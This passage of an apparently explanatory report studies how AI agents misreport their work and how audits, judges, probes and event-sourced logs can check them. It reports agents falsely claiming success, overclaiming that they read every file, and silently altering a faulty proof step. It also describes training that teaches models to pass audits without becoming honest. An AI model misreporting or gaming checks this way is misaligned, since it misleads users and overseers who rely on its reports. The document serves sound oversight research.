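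That is a poor policy for the reimbursement. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the owner knows her own return. An employee who misread her invoice, or whose payment hadn't yet appeared in the ledger when the auditor looked, would also face the $9,900 penalty.

Random audits also need a commitment to carry them out. If the threat works and everyone is honest, the audits find nothing and the company will be tempted to skip them. Townsend imagines a machine, such as an urn, that both parties know produces the agreed probabilities. This is easy in software. Code that the agents can't edit can draw a random number after each report arrives, so the agent doesn't know when writing it whether anyone will check.

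### Making it worthwhile to admit a failure

Regulators often ask companies to report their own violations, for example of environmental or safety rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added such reports to the standard model of law enforcement and found two advantages. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who come forward, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

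Suppose a factory that spills a chemical has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $400, which makes its expected penalty $80. If the authority charges $80 to any factory that reports its own spill, a spill costs the same on average as before, so factories have as much reason to prevent one. A factory that dislikes risk will prefer to report, and the inspectors can concentrate on factories that don't.

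For an agent, the equivalent is the score it gets for admitting that it failed. Let a successful claim score 1, whether it is true or merely undetected, and let a false claim that an audit exposes score −4. Write a for the score of an honest admission. The false claim has an expected score of 1 − 5pd, so admitting the failure is at least as good when:

pd ≥ (1 − a) / 5

If an admission scores 0, a false claim must have a 20% chance of being detected, as in the employee's case. If an admission scores 0.5, 10% is enough. If training penalizes an admitted failure as heavily as an exposed lie (a = −4), the required probability is 100%, and any gap in the audits makes lying the better option. But the score for admissions has to stay low enough to make trying worthwhile, because at a = 1 the agent does as well by giving up immediately as by making the payment.

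### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment in Denmark that compared what people report when they are the only source with what they report when the authorities already have the figure. The experiment used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

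In the audits, evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on income with third-party reports.

The deterrence formula can explain this: when an employer sends in the same figure, a computer can compare every return with it, so both p and d are close to 1 and an extra audit adds little. The experiment supports this explanation only in part. The authority randomised the audits and letters, but it couldn't randomise which income had a third-party report, and people with a lot of self-reported income may differ in other ways. The auditors also counted only the evasion they could find. They probably missed more where no outside record existed, which would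 make the true gap wider than the measured one.

In the reimbursement, the payment service plays the employer's role. Querying its ledger is so cheap that sampling makes little sense. Even if only one "paid" message in 1,000 were false, a query that catches 99% of false ones would be worth almost ten cents, much more than it costs to run. The orchestrator should check every payment and reserve random audits for statements about things no other system records, such as what the clerk said on the phone.

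### What counts as a penalty for a model

Unlike the Danish taxpayers, a deployed model has no money to lose, and its weights normally stay the same between runs. Taking the payment tool away from an agent after a false report protects the company, but the next run won't reflect what happened unless somebody writes it into the prompt. A warning in the prompt that auditors will check the work may change what the model writes, but it works as an instruction, and the formula can't predict the size of the effect.

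The formula fits training better. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores take the place of g and F, and the model doesn't need to calculate anything or want to avoid a penalty. If false claims score worse on average than honest admissions, training tends to make false claims rarer. This requires the model to produce some honest admissions during training, because the process can't reinforce an output that never occurs.

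Training can also reduce some honest errors if the model's uncertainty indicates when it may be wrong. Suppose the developer checks every claim and scores a true one 1, a false one −4 and an admission of doubt 0. A claim with probability r of being true has an expected score of r − 4(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above 80%. At 70%, the model would therefore score better on average by saying "not sure". This scoring doesn't help when the model misreads an invoice with complete confidence.

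Penalties work on the company that supplies the agent as they do on any other company. If a contract charges the supplier $400 each time the agent falsely reports "paid", the charge affects people who can test, retrain or replace the model.

### Learning to pass the audit

A training score depends on the auditor's verdict, so it can't distinguish an honest report from a false one that the auditor accepts. This problem doesn't show up in the average detection rate, d. Suppose half of an agent's false reports concern missing payments, which audits always expose, and the other half misdescribe invoices in ways that audits never expose. Then d averages 0.5, and auditing 40% of reports gives an average detection chance of 20%, which appears to satisfy the deterrence condition with the original penalty. But deterrence requires a 20% chance for each kind of false report, and the chance is 40% for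 false payment reports and zero for false invoice descriptions.

Training on these audits would discourage false payment reports but not false descriptions, and it would encourage false descriptions if they help claims go through. The audits would then find fewer and fewer problems, and a developer who looked only at the results could not tell whether the model had become honest in general.

One way to tell the difference is to keep a second kind of check out of training. The developer could train on ledger queries and the auditor's reading of the photos, then compare a sample of the agent's invoice descriptions with the hotels' own records. If the descriptions have become more accurate too, the training has probably taught the agent something broader than passing the first audit. The test loses its value if the developer uses it for scoring, or repeatedly picks whichever model does best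 on it, because the hotel records then become part of the audit the model learns to pass.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

The d in both formulas is the chance that an audit catches the errors the audited agent makes. An LLM judge's measured accuracy on other errors can be far higher than d. Suppose an auditing model catches 90% of the wrong amounts that a tester plants in invoices. It then audits a claims agent built on the same model, and 60% of that agent's errors are misreadings that the auditor shares and never catches. It catches 90% of the remaining 40%, so d is 0.36 instead of 0.9. With a 5% error rate and $100 at stake, the most an audit is worth falls from $4.50 to $1.80.

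A second copy of the auditor hardly helps. If each copy independently misses some of the errors it can catch, together they find 99% of those errors, which raises d only to 0.396, so the second audit is worth 18 cents per claim. A lookup in the hotel's booking system that catches 80% of all errors, including shared misreadings, would be worth up to $4 per claim as the only check, even though the auditing model caught more than 80% of the planted errors.

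## How often agents misreport their own work

Whether an audit is worth doing depends on how often agents' reports are false and how many of the false ones the auditor catches. Researchers have estimated both numbers by giving agents tasks whose outcome a program can check. Agents also misreport their work in real coding sessions, where it is harder to establish what they should have done and whether they did it.

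### Two benchmarks that check the final state

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a mobile phone company. A language model plays the customer. The agent under test talks to this customer and uses tools that read or change the company's database. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. After the conversation, a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

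The designers build each of the phone company's tasks from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. For that fault, one function turns airplane mode on before the conversation, another specifies the step that fixes it, and a third tests at the end whether the phone has service. The designers' software confirms in advance that the task fails this test until every fix is in place and then passes. An agent's claim that the phone works does not affect the result.

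Besides a correct final database, the airline and shop tests also require the agent to have told the customer everything essential, such as the flight times (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). A run can therefore fail even if the agent made every change the customer asked for.

In AppWorld, another benchmark, the agent writes code to operate imitations of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models to work in teams, a program then checks the final database against several conditions that a person wrote for the task. These conditions are much like the postcondition for claim 1047.

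### False success in customer service and personal apps

Advani used both benchmarks to count false successes. After dropping runs with damaged messages or no score, Advani had 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of them had failed. Software searched the agent's last message in each failed run for completion phrases, such as "successfully" or "all set", and failure phrases, such as "I cannot". A message with only completion phrases counted as a false success, and one with only failure phrases counted as an honest failure. The other 21% of failures were ambiguous because the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

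AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani started with 8,190 published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in four agent designs. Advani excluded two designs that never wrote "fail", because their status carried no information, and runs that stopped without writing a status. That left 1,879 failed runs. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the AppWorld rate may not apply to current agents.

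| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two designs, status written | 2,468 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 58% |

An orchestrator that receives "done" doesn't know whether the run failed, so it needs the share of false claims among all claims of success, not the share among failed runs. Advani found 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs on τ²-bench, so at least 7% of the claims of success were false. The share is higher if some successful runs didn't end with such a claim. On AppWorld, the selected designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of these claims (71%) were false.

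In τ²-bench, the phrase search can label a true statement as a false success. This happens if, for example, an airline agent issues the correct refund and says so, but fails the run because it forgot to explain a policy. Human annotators who read whole runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, which suggests that such cases are uncommon, although the annotators were classifying the closing message and may have missed some.

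False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning in these runs and found mostly arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. On AppWorld, false successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, while agents that reported failure made 37.

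### Why telecom might be different

The phone company's tasks produced only 15 false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks has 30 tools, including ones to read the phone's status bar and turn on mobile data. If the agent wrongly says the connection works, the customer can check the phone and correct the agent. Airline and retail customers have no tools, so they can't check whether a refund was issued.

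If the customer's access to the phone explains the low rate, giving a second party a view of the real state would be an effective safeguard. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Telecom scoring doesn't require the agent to tell the customer particular facts. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in the retail tasks of an earlier version of the benchmark. Advani's search phrases also include many words about refunds, bookings and cancellations, so the search could miss a false claim that a phone "is now working". To isolate the cause, researchers would need to keep the tasks the same and change only the customer's access to the phone. Others have already held τ²-bench tasks fixed in a similar way to test enforcement.

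### Spotting a false claim without the database

Advani also tested whether a checker could recognise false successes without querying the database. Such a checker gives each run a suspicion score. Its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a checker scores two false "paid" messages 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones 0.6 and 0.2, the false message scores higher in three of the four false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the checker tends to score true successes as more suspicious than false ones.

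Advani used five LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether agents had completed their tasks in τ²-bench runs. Advani tried several prompts, and no combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message and 0.58 when the message was included. When Sonnet was given the benchmark's own task specification, with the list of expected actions, its AUROC was 0.63.

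Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. When Advani compared false successes only with honest failures, every judge tended to rate the honest failures as less complete, even though the agent had failed in both cases. A company that relied on such a judge would give agents a worse rating for admitting a failure than for hiding it.

Simple trained classifiers did better. One weights the words and word pairs in the agent's last message by how distinctive they are and combines many small decision trees. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data and took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But its AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own work, and the classifier might stop working if agents' phrasing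 changed.

Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier did the ranking, but only 13% if the best judge did. This comparison is unfair to the judge. Its published precision and recall imply that almost half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. The classifier's figures imply a test set with about 7% false successes. The AUROC gap doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes.

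If agents claimed success in 1,000 runs and 70 of those claims were false, the classifier would flag 100 runs. About 50 of the flagged runs would be false successes, and the other 900 runs would contain about 20 more. The flags could help a team decide which conversations to read, but Advani recommends checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls and had an AUROC of at most 0.54, while a trained classifier had 0.95. Advani suggests that the judges took long, complicated sequences as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data. However, this test compared false successes with honest failures and included no successful runs, so a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and have an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier could tell from the calls whether a failing agent would admit failure, but the status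 field already states that. An orchestrator needs to separate the 1,425 false claims of success from the 589 true ones, which this test didn't measure.

### Signals inside the model

A checker with access to the model itself can use its *internal representations* as well as its text. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word fragment the model processes. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers at every step of an agent's run and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to estimate from them whether the agent's final report will falsely claim completion. The probe combines the representations from the first step, where the agent receives the task, the last few steps before the report, and the report step.

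The data came from 3,210 runs by three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B), which falsely claimed completion in 940 of them. Some tasks were impossible as stated, for example because the agent couldn't open a file or the source it needed was unavailable, while others worked normally. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best LLM judge.

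These judges did much better than Advani's, probably because their task was easier. Xu and colleagues counted honest admissions of failure as faithful reports, and a judge can recognise an admission from its wording. GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of about 0.8 when it saw only the final answer. The design may also have helped the probe, because every false report came from an impossible task. A probe that had only learned to recognise a missing file would therefore score above chance.

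The probe can also run while the agent is working. When its risk estimate exceeds 0.5, the software asks the agent to review what it has obtained and disclose any failed access or substitute source. With a neutral opening prompt, this reduced the rate of false completion reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. An opening instruction to report limitations honestly, without the probe, reduced the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. The baselines differed only in their opening prompts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from the request for a review.

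A company that uses a model only through a supplier's interface usually can't read the model's internal representations, so the supplier would have to run the probe.

### Claims to have read every file

The benchmarks above compare a claim with a result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents' claims with records of their actions. In its test, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and state the scope of the review. The five tasks, each with between 100 and 519 files, are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a planning exercise.

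Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models and Grok 4.6, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each task's files fitted within the context window of every proprietary model, so those models had room to read them all.

To measure coverage, the researchers identified the lines that occur in only one file of the collection. A file counts as *touched* if at least one of those lines appears in a tool result that the agent or one of its subagents received. Reading the file or running a search that returns such a line counts, but listing filenames doesn't. The rule is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

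Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In 409, the agent overclaimed by saying the review was complete, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. The agent acknowledged partial coverage in the remaining 152. The share of misleading reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them. Grok 4.6 left gaps unmentioned more often (54 omissions) than it overclaimed (8 overclaims).

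An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each incomplete review had claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or not mentioned it. The researchers' software gave the judge a list of the untouched files, so unlike Advani's judges, it didn't have to work out what had happened. It judged each review eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them, though a human reader might still disagree with some of its verdicts.

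The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that overclaimed missed 58.2%, and those that did not mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%. The last two groups probably missed more because they had read less. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. An overclaim makes a missed defect more dangerous because the user has no reason to look again.

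These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. A payment agent that makes one call and reads one reply has less opportunity to skip work.

### Requiring or forbidding subagents

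Dividing the files among several agents might make them less likely to skip some. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models in another 1,200 runs. The prompt told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half. The prompts were otherwise identical, and the agent followed the instruction in every run.

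| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews and left fewer of them incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But admissions that a review was incomplete fell more sharply, from 66 to 12, so a user with an incomplete review was less likely to be told.

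Delegation may not have made any agent less candid. Agents that would have admitted a gap when working alone may have closed it with help, which would leave mostly misleading reports among the reviews that were still incomplete. A lead agent may also assume that its subagents read everything it assigned them. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

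The researchers calculated coverage from the combined logs of the lead agent and its subagents, without using a model. An orchestrator written in ordinary code could do the same and attach the list of untouched files to the review before a user sees it, so the coverage figure doesn't have to come from the lead agent.

### Finishing without reporting

An agent can also complete a task and never report it. *Done, But Not Sure* tested agents on household tasks in a simulator, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agents saw only images from their own viewpoint and received no message about whether an action had worked. They had to end with a report before running out of steps. The evaluation scored the state of the room separately from the report.

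Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of all episodes, but Doubao both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1%, while InternVL did both in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the required state, it used up its steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to move around. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem and gave a false report in about 70% of episodes.

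When agents correctly reported a finished task, they did so within 0.9 to 1.9 steps of finishing on average, so allowing more time would probably not have produced many more correct reports. In another experiment, agents got feedback from the simulator when they were too far from an object or something blocked their path. With this feedback, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by less than one point, partly because it ended more episodes without any report.

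If a payment agent behaved like InternVL, it might pay claim 1047 and then run out of steps before sending "paid". The orchestrator therefore shouldn't treat a missing report as a failure, and needs to query the ledger in that case too.

### Reports that proved useful

Agents' reports of failure were much more reliable than their claims of success. In the AppWorld designs that Advani selected, agents wrote "fail" 454 times, and the totals indicate that the task had failed every time. (Advani's tables divide these runs between the two designs slightly differently, but the totals match.) An orchestrator could have sent all 454 tasks to another agent or a person without redoing finished work. However, these results come from old models on one benchmark.

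In OverclaimBench, the agents that admitted partial coverage missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group. Their reports were still useful because they showed where someone else should look. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the count for each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. An orchestrator could assign those 113 proofs to another agent. If Claude Opus 5 had claimed full coverage, the orchestrator would have had to recheck all 240 proofs or trust the review.

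An agent that accurately reports what it read may still have misunderstood it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then claimed that every step had a justification, when the faulty step alone had none. A log would show only that the model had read the file, so someone would have to check the proof itself to find this error.

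Developers can try to train models to admit failure more often. OpenAI reports that it reduced false claims by o3 by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. One possible reason is that every OverclaimBench task was feasible, and training a model to admit that a file is missing may not teach it to admit that it stopped reading after 136 files.

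## Systems that keep state outside the agents

Because agents' claims of success are often false, several systems let agents propose changes to the authoritative state but not write to it. Ordinary code checks each proposal, appends an event to a log if the proposal passes, and recomputes the current state from the log. Programmers call this use of a log *event sourcing* and used it in business software long before language models.

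### From a proposal to a new state

An ordinary database keeps a row for claim 1047 and overwrites its status whenever something changes. An event-sourced system keeps the events themselves, in order, and never edits them. To find the current status, a function starts from an empty state S₀ and applies one event at a time:

Sₙ = evolve(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The same log always gives the same state, provided that the function uses no random numbers and reads nothing except the log.

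Suppose the log contains the $100 claim and the approval. The payment agent proposes an event, a request to pay the employee $100 for claim 1047. The validating code checks that the proposal has all the required fields, that the payment agent's role allows it to request payments, that the approval covers this claim, payee and amount, and that the log has no earlier payment request for the claim. Every check passes, so the code appends the event, recomputes the status as "payment requested" and calls the payment service.

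The call times out, but the payment agent assumes it worked and proposes another event, "claim 1047 paid". The code rejects this proposal because only the component that receives the payment service's responses may record a payment. The code logs the rejection so an auditor can find it later, but the function that computes the state skips rejected proposals.

| Entry | Source | Content | Decision | Status of claim 1047 afterwards |
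|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims agent | Claim for $100 | Accepted | Submitted |
| 2 | Approving party | Approval of $100 | Accepted | Approved |
| 3 | Payment agent | Request to pay $100 | Accepted | Payment requested |
| 4 | Payment agent | "Paid", with no receipt | Rejected | Payment requested |
| 5 | Payment service | Receipt for $100 | Accepted | Paid |

The protection comes from the rule about who may record a payment. If the code checked only the format of proposals, entry 4 would pass, and everyone who recomputed the state would get the same wrong answer.

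The system also corrects mistakes by adding events. If the bank reverses the transfer, the code appends a reversal. The status then returns to unpaid, and the log still contains the original receipt.

When several agents propose changes at once, the system has to decide their order. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, a single process called the sequencer sets the order and does all the writing. A user's message, a model's reply or a finished tool call only adds a signal to the sequencer's queue. The sequencer also logs which actions are due before it starts them, so after a crash it can find in the log what it still has to do.

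### Two software projects under ESAA

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies event sourcing to software development. Agents can submit only two kinds of message, a result with proposed file changes or a report of a problem. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, checks each message against a *schema* (a formal description of the permitted fields and values) and against a contract for that type of task. It then writes the files, appends the events and recomputes the task list. A verification command replays the log and compares a hash of the resulting task list with the hash stored alongside the working copy, which exposes any mismatch between the two. A completed task can never reopen, so a defect found later becomes a new task.

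dos Santos Filho tried this on two projects. The first was a web page with nine tasks and 49 events. The second was a dashboard for a clinic, on which four agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked for about 15 hours and produced 86 events. The abstract reports that both runs ended in success, but the clinic project had finished only 31 of its 50 tasks at the time of the analysis.

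The orchestrator rejected no output in either project. Dos Santos Filho takes this as a sign that the strict format kept the agents within the rules. It also means neither project tested how the system handles a bad proposal. The clinic project's log used only five types of event, none of which records a rejection, so the zero there may be weak evidence that no rejections occurred.

A bigger weakness of the clinic log as evidence that tasks were finished is that dos Santos Filho doesn't explain who checked the acceptance results. Each completion event carries the agent's name and a set of these results, such as "Rules documented: true", and all 30 completions had positive results. If the agents filled in their own results, the log is only a permanent copy of their self-reports. The two projects show that the design is feasible, as dos Santos Filho concludes, but they include no comparison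 with agents working without it.

*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) extends the approach to what agents know about a shared conversation. The log records each event, who produced it and in which workspace. Developers can add search indexes or generated wikis later, but only as copies derived from the log. The same rule would be useful for handoffs, because if an orchestrator's summary of claim 1047 contained an error, another agent could discard it and write a new one from the original events.

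### A log that includes the model's answers

In ActiveGraph, which Nakajima (2026) describes in *The Log is the Agent*, developers write pieces of code called behaviours, each of which runs when a certain kind of change appears in the shared state. There is no central orchestrator. For the reimbursement, a new claim could trigger a behaviour that asks a model to read the invoice, and the model's reading could trigger a request for approval. Whatever a behaviour does becomes a new event, which may trigger other behaviours.

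ActiveGraph stores every model response under a hash of the full request and looks it up instead of calling the model again, so a run can be replayed despite the models' randomness. This also makes it cheap to *fork* a run, which means copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. A company could test a stricter expense policy from the approval step onwards without paying again for the model calls that read the invoices.

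Nakajima demonstrates the system on a built-in example that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader can trace each claim in the final memos back to a document and a model request. Two runs produced identical logs, but every model and tool response came from a recording, so the demonstration tests replay and provides no evidence about how consistently live agents behave. Nakajima doesn't claim that ActiveGraph makes agents more accurate, and only proposes that agents might one day use forks to test changes to themselves.

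With such a log, an auditor who found a wrong amount for claim 1047 could trace it to the model call that misread the invoice photo.

A follow-up paper, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026), checks these claims on 5,540 public logs. Recomputing the state from a shortened log gave consistent results at all 317,296 points where a log could be cut. But the paper also shows that the order of events can change the outcome of a live run, even if no two behaviours write to the same field.

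Suppose an approval and a fraud alert for claim 1047 arrive together. One behaviour reacts to approvals by checking for an alert and releasing the payment if it finds none. The company therefore pays only if the runtime processes the approval before the alert. Only one behaviour writes the payment decision, so software that looks for conflicting writes would find no problem. Replaying the log from either order would reproduce its outcome exactly, so a successful replay doesn't mean that the outcome was right.

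### What OpenHands measured

OpenHands is a popular open-source project for coding agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how its second version keeps everything that changes during a run in a single conversation state, which includes an append-only event log. The software checks each tool call against the tool's schema, runs the tool and appends the result. When the history becomes too long for the model, the software replaces older events in the model's input with a summary but keeps the full log. The details of a payment that the model requested hundreds of steps earlier may therefore be missing from its input but are still in the log.

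Wang and colleagues measured the delay this design adds by replaying 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Recovering from a crash took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. Their text gives a maximum of under 20 milliseconds, which matches the time for the replay alone. The delay from logging is negligible because a model call usually takes 1 to 30 seconds.

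Wang and colleagues also ran the old and new versions side by side in production for 15 days. Errors caused by the system itself, rather than the model provider, fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. They attribute this drop to running the agent and its tools together, which removed the network connection where many of the old failures occurred, so it is not evidence for event sourcing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0% with either version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 8.2 percentage points more with the new one, which they attribute to the new version's support for the model's extended reasoning.

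### PatchBoard's write permissions

OpenHands checks the format of a tool call, but a team of agents also needs rules about which agent may change what. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces messages between agents with proposed edits to a shared document in JSON, a structured text format. Before work starts, a language model called the Architect writes a blueprint containing the document's schema, the fields each worker may read and write, a limit on how much text each worker receives, and rules about which changes call which worker.

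A program called the kernel then handles every edit. It applies the edit to a temporary copy of the document and commits it only if five conditions hold:

Accept = Syntax ∧ Auth ∧ Applies ∧ Valid ∧ Inv

- Syntax: the edit is well formed and uses only permitted operations.
- Auth: the worker has permission to write to every field that the edit changes.
- Applies: the edit works on the current document.
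- Valid: the resulting document fits the schema.
- Inv: the change obeys any further rules in the blueprint.

An edit can include a test, such as "claim 1047 is still unpaid", so that the edit fails if another agent has changed the status in the meantime. The kernel logs rejected edits with the reason and leaves the document unchanged.

For the reimbursement, a blueprint could let the claims agent add its reading of the invoice but not change the claim's approval status. The weak point is that a language model writes these permissions. The kernel checks that the blueprint is well formed, but it can't check whether the permissions are sensible. If the Architect lets the payment agent write to the "paid" field, the kernel will accept every false "paid" the agent writes. For payments, a person should write the permissions or at least review them.

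Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. They ran 126 games five times each, which gives 630 episodes per system, and allowed 20 steps per episode. They compared PatchBoard with LangGraph, a framework that represents agents' work as a graph of steps, and Flock, in which agents publish results to a shared board. All three used the same model, Qwen-plus. The last row of the table multiplies the tokens per solved episode by the success rate. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

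| | PatchBoard | Flock | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes solved | 533 (84.6%) | 388 (61.6%) | 194 (30.8%) |
| Tokens per solved episode | 45,500 | 64,200 | 368,300 |
| Average tokens per episode | about 38,500 | about 39,500 | about 113,400 |

PatchBoard and Flock used almost the same number of tokens per episode. PatchBoard's lower cost per solved episode comes from solving more of them.

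### What the PatchBoard comparison bundles together

The three systems differed in much more than how they handled state. The LangGraph version had a supervisor that coordinated a planner, an agent that chose actions and a critic. The Flock version had only a planner and an executor. PatchBoard had a planner, an actor, a verifier and a procedure for repairing bad actions. It also gave each worker a short, tailored extract of the document and used a schema written for the task.

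Any of these differences could affect the success rate. In one PatchBoard run, the actor proposed putting the apple on the table before it had gone to the table. The verifier caught the mistake and requested a repair, and the actor then went to the table first. Flock had no verifier. But LangGraph had a critic and still did worst, so having a second agent check each action can't be the whole explanation.

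Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran further tests to separate the causes. Two simpler systems, in which agents shared a plain or a structured document without PatchBoard's kernel, solved fewer episodes than PatchBoard. When the researchers removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time, success fell most, and by similar amounts, without the edit-and-schema interface and without the limits on what each worker reads. PatchBoard also did best with the smallest of the three text limits they tried. Controlling what agents read therefore seems to have mattered about as much as controlling how they write. Experiments that vary only enforcement are a better measure of its effect.

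The researchers also inserted 200 faults of each type and counted how many got into the shared state:

| Fault | Plain shared document | Structured shared document | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Write without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim in a valid format | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The zeros are expected, since code checks every edit against fixed rules. The 43% is more informative. A kernel can stop a payment agent from writing "paid", but it can't detect that "the invoice shows $160" is false when the agent assigned to read invoices reports it. In a separate test on 240 questions that require evidence from several documents, the three systems were similarly accurate, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

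### Who may accept a task as complete

Write permissions can also determine who marks a task as finished. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a worker that believes it has finished submits a completion claim with evidence. A separate verifier accepts the claim only if 11 conditions hold, including that the claim matches the agreed success criteria, the evidence is strong enough, the information is up to date, and no objection is outstanding. If a condition fails or is unclear, the task stays open. The orchestrator also can't change a worker's "partial" to "done".

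The verifier can read the work but can't change it. If it could repair a faulty result and then accept it, the repair would have no independent check, and readers of the log could no longer tell checks from repairs. For claim 1047, the verifier could query the payment service's ledger but couldn't send a missing payment.

The verifier does need that query or a receipt, because otherwise it may accept the payment agent's own statement as evidence.

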